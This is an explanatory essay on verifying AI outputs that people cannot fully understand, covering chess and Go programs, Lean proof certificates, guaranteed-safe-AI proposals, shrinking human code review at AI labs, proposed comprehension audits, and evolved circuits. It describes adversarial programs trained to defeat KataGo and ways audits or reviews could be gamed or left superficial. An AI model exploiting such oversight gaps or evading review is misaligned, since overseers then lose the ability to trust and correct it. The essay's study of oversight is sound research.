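Chess tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. For most of those moves, the only reason anyone can give is that the move brings checkmate one move nearer and the alternatives do not. The chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would play such endings no better than someone who had learned the game the day before.

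Anyone can check a tablebase without relying on the track record of the program that built it. Each entry depends only on the entries one move away, so a second program can go through the whole table and confirm that the entries are consistent with each other. The result is as certain as mathematics, barring faulty software or hardware.

Some of this play can be learned. In 1978 the computer scientist Ken Thompson had a tablebase for king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet he could beat it within 50 moves and failed, because it defended with moves that looked wrong to him. After a few weeks of study he tried another position and won on the 50th move.

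A tablebase's results are certain only under the rules its builders programmed. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Many tablebases left out this rule, so some of their "wins" are draws in a tournament. Later ones include it.

### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for contradictions between a system's answers to related questions. Each of their rules has the form

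P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where f is the system, P is a relation between the questions and Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the forecaster doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the reviewer can't tell which.

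Chess has several such rules, and even a beginner can confirm them. If the two players swap positions, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation. Without pawns or castling, no move depends on the board's direction, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. Fluri and colleagues tested these rules on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

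| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation differs by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, and the pawnless positions that produced most of them seldom occur in master games. But one did occur in a position from a master game, where Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Fluri and colleagues played that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program designed to search for contradictions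 found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

Consistency checks can prove that a system is wrong, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is right. A program that called every position a draw would pass all four. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues extended the method to more kinds of forecast and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy for forecasts that nobody can score yet, though the link might well disappear if developers trained a system to pass the checks.

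### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

A more determined search for errors can find weaknesses even in a superhuman Go program. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Amateurs can beat these opponents, yet one of them won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It steered the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges and that people easily learn to handle. KataGo's own estimates did not reveal the problem. *Adversarial policies in Go* analyses a game against a similar opponent in which KataGo rated its chance of winning at over 90% by the ninth move but lost.

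Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, adding examples of the troublesome positions to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, it won 92% of its games. Another attacker won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

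They then alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of its games against it. They also tried a different type of neural network in KataGo, and the program still had the weakness. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the defender searched deeply. In 2026, as Morse explains to Lantz, enthusiasts were still collecting positions that KataGo misreads so that it could train on them.

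Ordinary games had revealed little of this because ordinary opponents rarely create such positions. An amateur could have spotted many of these blunders, so a reviewer who is much weaker than a system overall can still catch some of its worst errors. But it is hard to know when to overrule the system, and an amateur who overruled KataGo whenever a move looked wrong would make its play far worse.

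### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Reviewers could also try to learn why the program plays as it does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone. They looked for patterns in its neural network that were stronger in its preferred line of play than in the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate "concept" and represented it with chess positions in which it seemed to underlie AlphaZero's plan.

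They then kept a candidate only if an early version of AlphaZero that did not already play these positions well got better at them after training on examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further filter removed 27.1% of the rest because they fitted human games just as well as AlphaZero's own. In one surviving example, most players would press an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. According to the study, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

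Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Out of 12 puzzles, the first grandmaster went from 0 to 5 correct, the second from 4 to 7 and the third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

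This is decent evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered. But the study had only four participants and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters could predict the program. Prediction is part of comprehension, but they might still have been unable to say why the moves work. Schut and colleagues also warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

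The grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had learned from a few examples, so the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's play is teachable. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) gives some reason for caution. In it, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess network of grandmaster strength and could identify familiar human concepts in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

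### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, a certificate can be a proof written for a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean reduces the proof to elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The check is the same regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

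Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a simple proof checker takes only a few hundred lines of code. People can study those lines closely and then rely on the checker without understanding the proof. Programmers have also written independent checkers for Lean to guard against mistakes in its kernel.

But a person still has to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any definitions those depend on. Familiar symbols can be misleading. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing any number by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but a reader who doesn't know them may misunderstand what Lean has proved. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible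 by 17, because there are no such primes.

The reader should also look at the list of assumptions, which Lean can print, because an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. For the Navier–Stokes proof, these checks cover only a small part of the Lean code, but they require an expert, since the reader has to know what the equations and a singularity are to recognise a wrong definition.

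### Whether people must be able to survey a proof

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They showed that any smallest counterexample must contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample. A computer took over a thousand hours to do the second part, which no one could have repeated by hand.

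The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is correct. Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable, and Tymoczko argued that mathematicians believed the computer's part on the same kind of evidence that a scientific experiment provides. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof.

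Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, and that a proof doesn't stop being one because it is too long for them to survey. Being able to survey a proof doesn't guarantee that it is correct either. Mathematicians could survey Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem, but they missed its flaw for eleven years.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-color theorem's proof that the proof assistant Coq could check. Readers could now rely on a small general-purpose checker that many other people had used and examined, instead of programs that Appel and Haken had written for this one problem. An undetected error is much less likely in such a proof than in a long one that only people have read, but the computer could still malfunction, so this doesn't refute Tymoczko's claim that the evidence is partly empirical.

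A certificate doesn't make a proof understandable, though. Gonthier's readers could be more confident than before that four colours are enough and still have no short explanation of why.

### The AI proofs of 2026

Mathematicians faced the same question many times in 2026, and in some cases they understood the proof soon after it appeared. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The question of whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They concern two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate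 the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The theorem implies that no such limit holds for the permanent.

This is a claim about every possible method of calculation, so no number of failed attempts could have established it. It has the same form as the claim that no feature of a plan does severe harm. A proof could settle it because mathematicians had exact definitions of a method and of how to measure the computation it takes. Both proofs have Lean versions, so a reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can concentrate on those definitions.

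In the same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) in The Quantum Insider. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had also worked through and understood it. So an AI-written proof may be opaque when it appears and become clear once experts have studied it.

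People went further with the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The fastest known methods took time that grew roughly with the square of the list's length, and many results in computer science assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that one could. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), lowering the exponent to 1.9992. Their improvements are good evidence that they understood the proof, since they had to know which parts they could change.

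For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent in the 3SUM result reduces the work by only about 1%, ignoring constant factors. Nobody could have confirmed the theorem by timing a program, so reviewers had to rely on the proof.

### Why there is no certificate for "causes no catastrophe"

The rules of Go settle who has won, and a theorem in Lean has an exact statement. Nobody has an agreed specification for "causes no catastrophe". Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend certificates to the effects of AI systems all the same, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their proposal has three parts:

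- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Reviewers do not need to understand the AI system, just as they need not understand whoever wrote a Lean proof. But the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification, and people have to judge both.

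The specification is hard to write because harm is vague and depends on circumstances. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. A measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary cases and fail once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal account of what a system should do, and that AI could help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. The first reply shows that rival approaches have the same problem, but doesn't solve it. The second is more promising, although people would still have to decide which draft is right.

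A safety proof can also be valid but useless if its world model omits the effect that matters, as any model of a refrigerator in 1950 would have omitted the ozone layer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even with a perfect model of physics, a reviewer could not tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Andrew Dickson objects more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs can only be about approximations of the physical world.

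Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is helpful only if ε is tiny. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of a thousand steps, the guarantee is about 37%. A 99% guarantee would require an error rate of about one in a hundred thousand, and someone would have to justify that figure for circumstances that have never occurred.

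They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. That may be true, but people may not be able to inspect the model such a system uses. They concede that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and understandable. They suggest describing a range of things that people might do and requiring a proof that covers all of them. The wider the range, the fewer useful plans anyone could prove safe. Their strongest reply is that every approach depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Reviewers can challenge stated assumptions much more easily than unstated ones.

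The proposal looks most practical for narrow tasks. One of its examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a given list, which would be valuable even though it offers no protection against pathogens missing from the list. Another is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification would require the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. A translation could meet this specification and still reproduce other harmful behaviour in the original program.

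## Reviewing codebases too large to read

Most software has no specification exact enough to prove that the code meets it. Suppose an AI system writes a 400,000-line payment system for a shop, and someone has to decide whether to switch it on. A programmer could understand almost any line of it, but reading it all would take months, so the reviewer has to rely on partial checks.

### What a reviewer can still check

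The reviewer can start with the list of requirements and check which part of the system meets each one. They would soon notice if there were no way to give a refund. But requirements mostly describe what people want a system to do. The shop probably never wrote down that the system must not erase its records once a year, so checking the list would not reveal that it does.

The reviewer can also study how the parts of the system fit together. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small team at OpenAI built in five months using Codex, the company's programming agent. The product has about a million lines of code, none written by a person. The code for each business area is divided into a fixed series of layers, which may depend on each other in only one direction. Shared services such as login enter through a single interface, and automatic checks reject any change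 that breaks these rules. A reviewer who knows this can read that interface closely instead of searching a million lines for every use of the login system. But the rules only govern which parts may connect, so code can follow them and still calculate the wrong amount. Codex also wrote the automatic checks, so someone has to check that they work.

Test results are direct evidence of what the system does, but only in the conditions tested. A system with 30 independent on/off settings has over a billion possible combinations. Programmers often report "coverage", but 100% coverage means only that the tests ran every line at least once, not that they tried every combination. An AI system that misunderstood the task may have written the same misunderstanding into the tests. Tests that fail only occasionally are also hard to interpret. Lopopolo's team often reruns them, on the grounds that waiting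 holds up work and mistakes are easy to correct. That is reasonable for a product whose faults are easy to fix, but an occasional failure may be the only warning of a serious fault.

Restricting permissions requires the least understanding of the code. If the payment system runs under an account that cannot delete records, nothing in the 400,000 lines can delete them unless the mechanism that enforces this restriction is flawed. The shop has to foresee that deleting records would be dangerous, but not how the code might do it. However, the system needs some dangerous permissions to do its job, such as permission to charge customers' cards, which also lets it charge the wrong ones.

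Reviewers can also list the outside software the system uses and look up its known flaws, though this misses undiscovered ones. Instead of using a whole outside library, Lopopolo's team sometimes had Codex rewrite the part they needed. This shortens the list but may replace code that thousands of programmers have used with code that nobody has read.

Finally, the reviewer can read a sample. If the system handles errors carelessly throughout, a few dozen files will probably show it. But if one file out of 2,000 contains an instruction that erases records, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 5% chance of picking that file. Reading the riskiest files first helps if the reviewer guesses correctly which those are. Other faults come from how files work together. One file might store prices in pence and another read them as pounds, and each would look fine by itself.

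### Evidence from open-source AI projects

Open-source projects provide some evidence of how closely people still read code. On GitHub, which hosts many of them, a programmer proposes a change, other people can comment on particular lines, and someone merges the change into the shared code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied GitHub records for 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before programming agents were in use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Merged changes rose from about 54,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because more projects were active. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code.

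| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, detected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comment rate relative to early 2024 | 100% | 46% | 36% |

People therefore went on reviewing changes about as often as before, but wrote far fewer comments per line. The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes disappears when Bodkin and colleagues give more weight to projects with more regular contributors. Human review dropped more clearly for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, usually with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, although the drop was much smaller in projects that were active throughout.

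Much of the fall in comments per line is due to larger changes. The study's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use, and to 770 with it. Comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups. This would happen if reviewers gave each change a fairly fixed amount of attention, regardless of its length. It would also happen if the extra lines were mostly routine material that never attracted comments, and the study does count automatically generated files.

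Comments are only a proxy for understanding. A reviewer may understand a change completely and have nothing to say, or complain about a variable's name without understanding anything else. Reviewers may also have less to say when an AI tool has already fixed the style and simple bugs, or they may have asked their questions earlier, in conversations with the coding agent that GitHub does not record. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither falling nor stable figures prove how well reviewers understand the code. But they cite earlier research in which software had fewer defects after release when more people took part in reviewing it, so the decline is still a reason to look more closely.

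The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is also imprecise, because the study can detect AI use only where a tool leaves a trace. It found traces in 17% of the changes submitted in the last quarter, so at least that share was AI-assisted. The changes with "no detected AI use" must include many that an AI system helped write, which may partly explain why their comment rate fell almost as much as that of the AI-assisted changes.

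Other studies found different patterns. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that occurred. People often took part by telling an agent what to do next, without assessing the code separately. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. These results can all be true if many changes get hardly any attention while the ones people discuss take longer to settle. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, only 20–26% of ordinary merged changes had any human comment on a particular line, so most of the reviews they counted may have been little more than an approval.

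### How much the leading laboratories still read

The leading AI companies keep most of their code private. They publish how much of it AI writes, but Bodkin and colleagues found no company that publishes figures on how well its staff understand it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) reports that one AI company was merging more than 30,000 changes a day by September. Spending five minutes on each change would take more than 300 full-time reviewers.

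OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day in mid-August. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were therefore still following the work to some extent, but they may have intervened because a result looked wrong, without opening the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague of his who posts under the name roon wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two people's impressions, but they fit Lopopolo's account of a team that allows human review of changes but doesn't require it.

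The most detailed description comes from the team that makes Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says the team aims to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), Claude runs the tests, several AI agents look for bugs, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate pass looks for security problems. A classifier then assigns the change to a risk tier. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that human experts should still review security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of the program, and that one change went through more than fifty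 rounds of review overnight.

From June to September, the team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, and the share it later undid fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that reading less did not cause many more obvious faults, but weaker evidence about hidden ones, because programmers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. A flaw that causes damage once a year would not have affected the figures.

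paddo's main objection is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, which also wrote most of the code. In paddo's own work, a different company's model might share fewer of Claude's blind spots, and a second model found serious bugs in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. These were one programmer's logs and not a random sample, so the true rate could be much lower, but it would have to be very much lower to be reassuring.

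*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders outside the leading laboratories. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Addy Osmani, a co-author of the Claude Code team's account, argues that people no longer need to read every line, but that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. That person has a reason to be careful but may still lack the knowledge to decide well.

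### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that knowledge directly with what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose a piece of an AI company's research or engineering, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. The work may include hundreds of merged changes. The auditors study it without telling the people responsible, then call them at short notice to a meeting of about ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence.

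The contributors have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. Each important aspect needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it. The contributors must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but they don't have to explain why a neural network acts as it does if nobody else in the field can.

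If the team fails, the company must stop all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the company suspends the team's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. Barrett and colleagues' tests of decision-makers are broadly similar, but Bodkin and colleagues add a consequence for failure that is agreed in advance.

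An invented example shows what the auditors look for. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every change, and the tests pass. The team describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, the team leader says that the program leaves that model out of the ranking. But the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model can come first. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

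The leader could have passed a test on the system's structure, and each line of the scoring code may have been easy to read. The auditors found the gap only by asking a follow-up question about an unusual case. A reviewer who relied on tests would probably have missed the gap in such a case.

A team can pass an audit without doing good work. In another invented case, an engineer sees a test score swing by six points, runs the test again and reports the second, more normal result. The engineer describes this clearly but admits having no justification for discarding the first result. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because it understood what it had done. A team that fully understood a harmful system could pass for the same reason.

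### How many audits are enough

The auditors can't examine everything, so they take a sample. If a share p of all contributions would fail an audit, one randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − p. If the contributions are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the team does not understand 25% of its work, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99.2%. Sixteen would fall just short of 99%. The numbers rise quickly as failures become rarer:

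| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Chance with 17 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 58% |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 16% |

A small sample is therefore a good way to find out that a company has widely lost track of its own work, which is the problem Bodkin and colleagues mainly have in mind, but it is unlikely to catch a single dangerous contribution. If a company produces 1,000 contributions and does not understand 250 of them, 17 random audits will find about four of the 250. The company would then know that it had a problem, but not where the other 246 were. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing work that looks suspicious, for instance because a team's output has tripled while its comments have fallen.

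The formula's p is also the share that would fail an audit, which equals the share that nobody understands only if audits catch every case. If auditors missed half of the cases, p would drop from 25% to 12.5%. Seventeen audits would then have about a 90% chance of finding a failure, and it would take 35 audits to reach 99%.

### Objections to the audits

This makes superficial audits a serious worry. Contributors might study the code the night before, or auditors might lack the expertise to notice a bad answer. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time to cram, that auditors ask what people understood when they approved the work, and that the auditors would have weeks of training and access to internal documents. They also want a culture without blame, so that staff have less reason to hide what they don't know. That may be hard to maintain when a failure delays a release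 the whole company is waiting for.

Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be a law requiring audits by outsiders the company does not choose. Without one, companies under competitive pressure could weaken the audits or drop them. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees' access, but neither has promised to let them test what its staff understand.

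The time needed for audits looks manageable. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months, or about 1,000 hours in total, and take about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting onboarding. This is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. Doing what is required to pass would take a company more time than the audits themselves, since its engineers would need to understand work that they now accept without reading.

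Nobody has run a pilot yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They would want two auditors grading separately to agree at least 90% of the time. They also concede that a pilot that found no gaps would be hard to interpret, because either the staff understood their work or the audit missed what they didn't understand. A pilot could test for this by including some work that the staff were known not to understand and checking whether the auditors noticed.

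A more basic objection is that AI reviewers might make human understanding unnecessary. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that people should stay responsible until someone does. Their answer seems right where a mistake could be catastrophic. But the audits examine one contribution at a time, so they could miss cases where two teams each understand their own work but not what happens when the two are combined.

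### Whether code will stay readable

The audits assume that people could understand the code with enough effort. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit expects that to change. He argues that AI-written code looks familiar only because AI systems learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but after training against themselves they started to play moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. As developers train AI systems to write code that works well, Shavit expects the systems to find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly". Programs would become "algorithmic objects", which people test from outside as a physicist tests a piece of nature. People would rely on AI tools to establish that a program is correct and safe, and could ask the AI that wrote it to analyse or change it.

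Most of the evidence so far is against Shavit's prediction. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 but about equal to it by mid-2026, and the company's idea of good code includes being understandable to another engineer. This is not strong evidence, because it is a company's report of its employees' opinions. Lopopolo's team designed its code to be easy for Codex to read, without much regard for human taste. The code had strict layers, consistent names, file size limits and up-to-date documentation, which most human programmers would also welcome. An agent can take in only a limited amount of code at a time, so it benefits from order for much the same reason that people do.

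Some signs favour Shavit's view. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. By April 2026, Claude could achieve a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of four times. Code tuned this heavily for speed is often hard to follow, although Anthropic does not report whether this code was. Future agents that can take in far more code at once may also need tidy files less.

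The comparison with chess is imperfect, because self-play rewards a program only for winning. Developers training an AI system to write code can also reward clarity, if they are willing to accept any loss of performance, so they partly control whether the code becomes unreadable.

Hardly anyone now reads the low-level instructions that run on a computer's processor, so one reader of Shavit's essay saw nothing new in any of this. Programmers write in a more readable language, and a compiler translates it into those instructions. But a compiler has an exact task, which is to preserve the meaning of code that people can still read. An AI system that starts from a paragraph of English has to fill in thousands of details that the paragraph leaves open, and the code may be the only complete record of how it did so. If nobody could read the code, the shop could still test its payment system and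 deny it permission to delete anything, but it couldn't look up what the system does on a day that nobody had thought to test.

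## Testing molecules and circuits nobody can explain

People can already measure what some circuits and molecules do without being able to explain why they do it, as Shavit predicts will happen with code. Many of these circuits and molecules come from a search, in which a program proposes candidates, scores each one and makes new candidates from the best. A search can use any effect that raises the score, including effects that the person who set it up never considered.

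### A circuit that worked in one corner of one chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search to design an electronic circuit. The circuit had to output a high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and a low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally include a clock to time the tones, but Thompson left it out and limited the search to a 10 by 10 block of cells on a programmable chip. Each cell responds within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so it was not obvious that such a circuit could work.

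The program started with 50 random configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played the tones and scored how well the output voltage separated them. It then made the next 50 by mixing and randomly altering the best. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports that after 5,000 rounds the circuit told the tones apart almost perfectly.

To find out how, Thompson fixed cells at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered. Most of the hundred cells did not matter, but a few did, even though no wiring connected them to the part of the circuit that produced the output. They must have affected the output by some route that a circuit diagram leaves out, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic interference between neighbouring cells. The configuration performed worse on a different part of the same chip, and it was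 reliable only over the range of about 10°C that had occurred in the laboratory during the search.

A reviewer who only played the two tones would have approved this circuit, and would have been right about that block of cells at that temperature. Moving the circuit to another block of cells or warming it up was enough to reveal its limits without anyone understanding it, but someone had to think of trying those tests.

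Every score came from the same block of cells, so the search did not penalize circuits for relying on that chip's peculiarities. A designer could instead score each candidate on several chips at several temperatures. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* suggests that allowances of this kind could make such circuits work across devices, though evolved hardware has no mainstream use. Engineers now use the small physical differences between chips, however, to give each chip its own identity code.

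Thompson and Paul Layzell published a partial explanation of this circuit in 1999, though producing it took them far longer than testing a replacement would. Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey told the magazine Discover that people can't analyse how evolved robots work, which would have been too pessimistic about this circuit.

### Wireless chips with shapes no engineer would draw

Chips for wireless signals contain patterns of metal that filter, split or combine the signals. Engineers usually begin with a familiar pattern and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from the behaviour the engineer wants. Researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras trained a neural network to predict how a pattern will behave,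 and a search uses those predictions to find a suitable pattern within minutes.

If each square in a 16 by 16 grid can be metal or empty, there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible patterns. *Does This Count as Alien Technology?* explains that the usual templates confine engineers to a small part of this range. The patterns the search finds often look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, has said that people can't really understand them but that they can work better than conventional designs. He has also said that human designers still have to correct the software's mistakes.

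Here, though, the reviewer knows the relevant physics. The laws of electromagnetism are exact enough for a simulator to calculate how any such pattern will behave, without relying on the neural network that helped to choose it. Engineers can then make the chip and measure it. They can also predict what would happen if the metal were slightly thicker by running the calculation again. Such prediction is half of comprehension, but they still lack an explanation of the pattern that is shorter than the calculation.

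This helps explain why an opaque design can be less fragile than Thompson's circuit. *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, describes a separate project on 3D-printed microwave devices. It reports that designs found by a similar method keep performing well despite small manufacturing variations.

ZME Science warns that such "black-box" chips could fail in unforeseen ways in medical devices or vehicles, and that engineers may find errors harder to trace. The second problem seems more serious. A passive piece of metal can do little except pass signals well or badly, so it has few ways to fail unexpectedly. But if it passes them badly, an engineer who doesn't know why the pattern works won't know which square to change.

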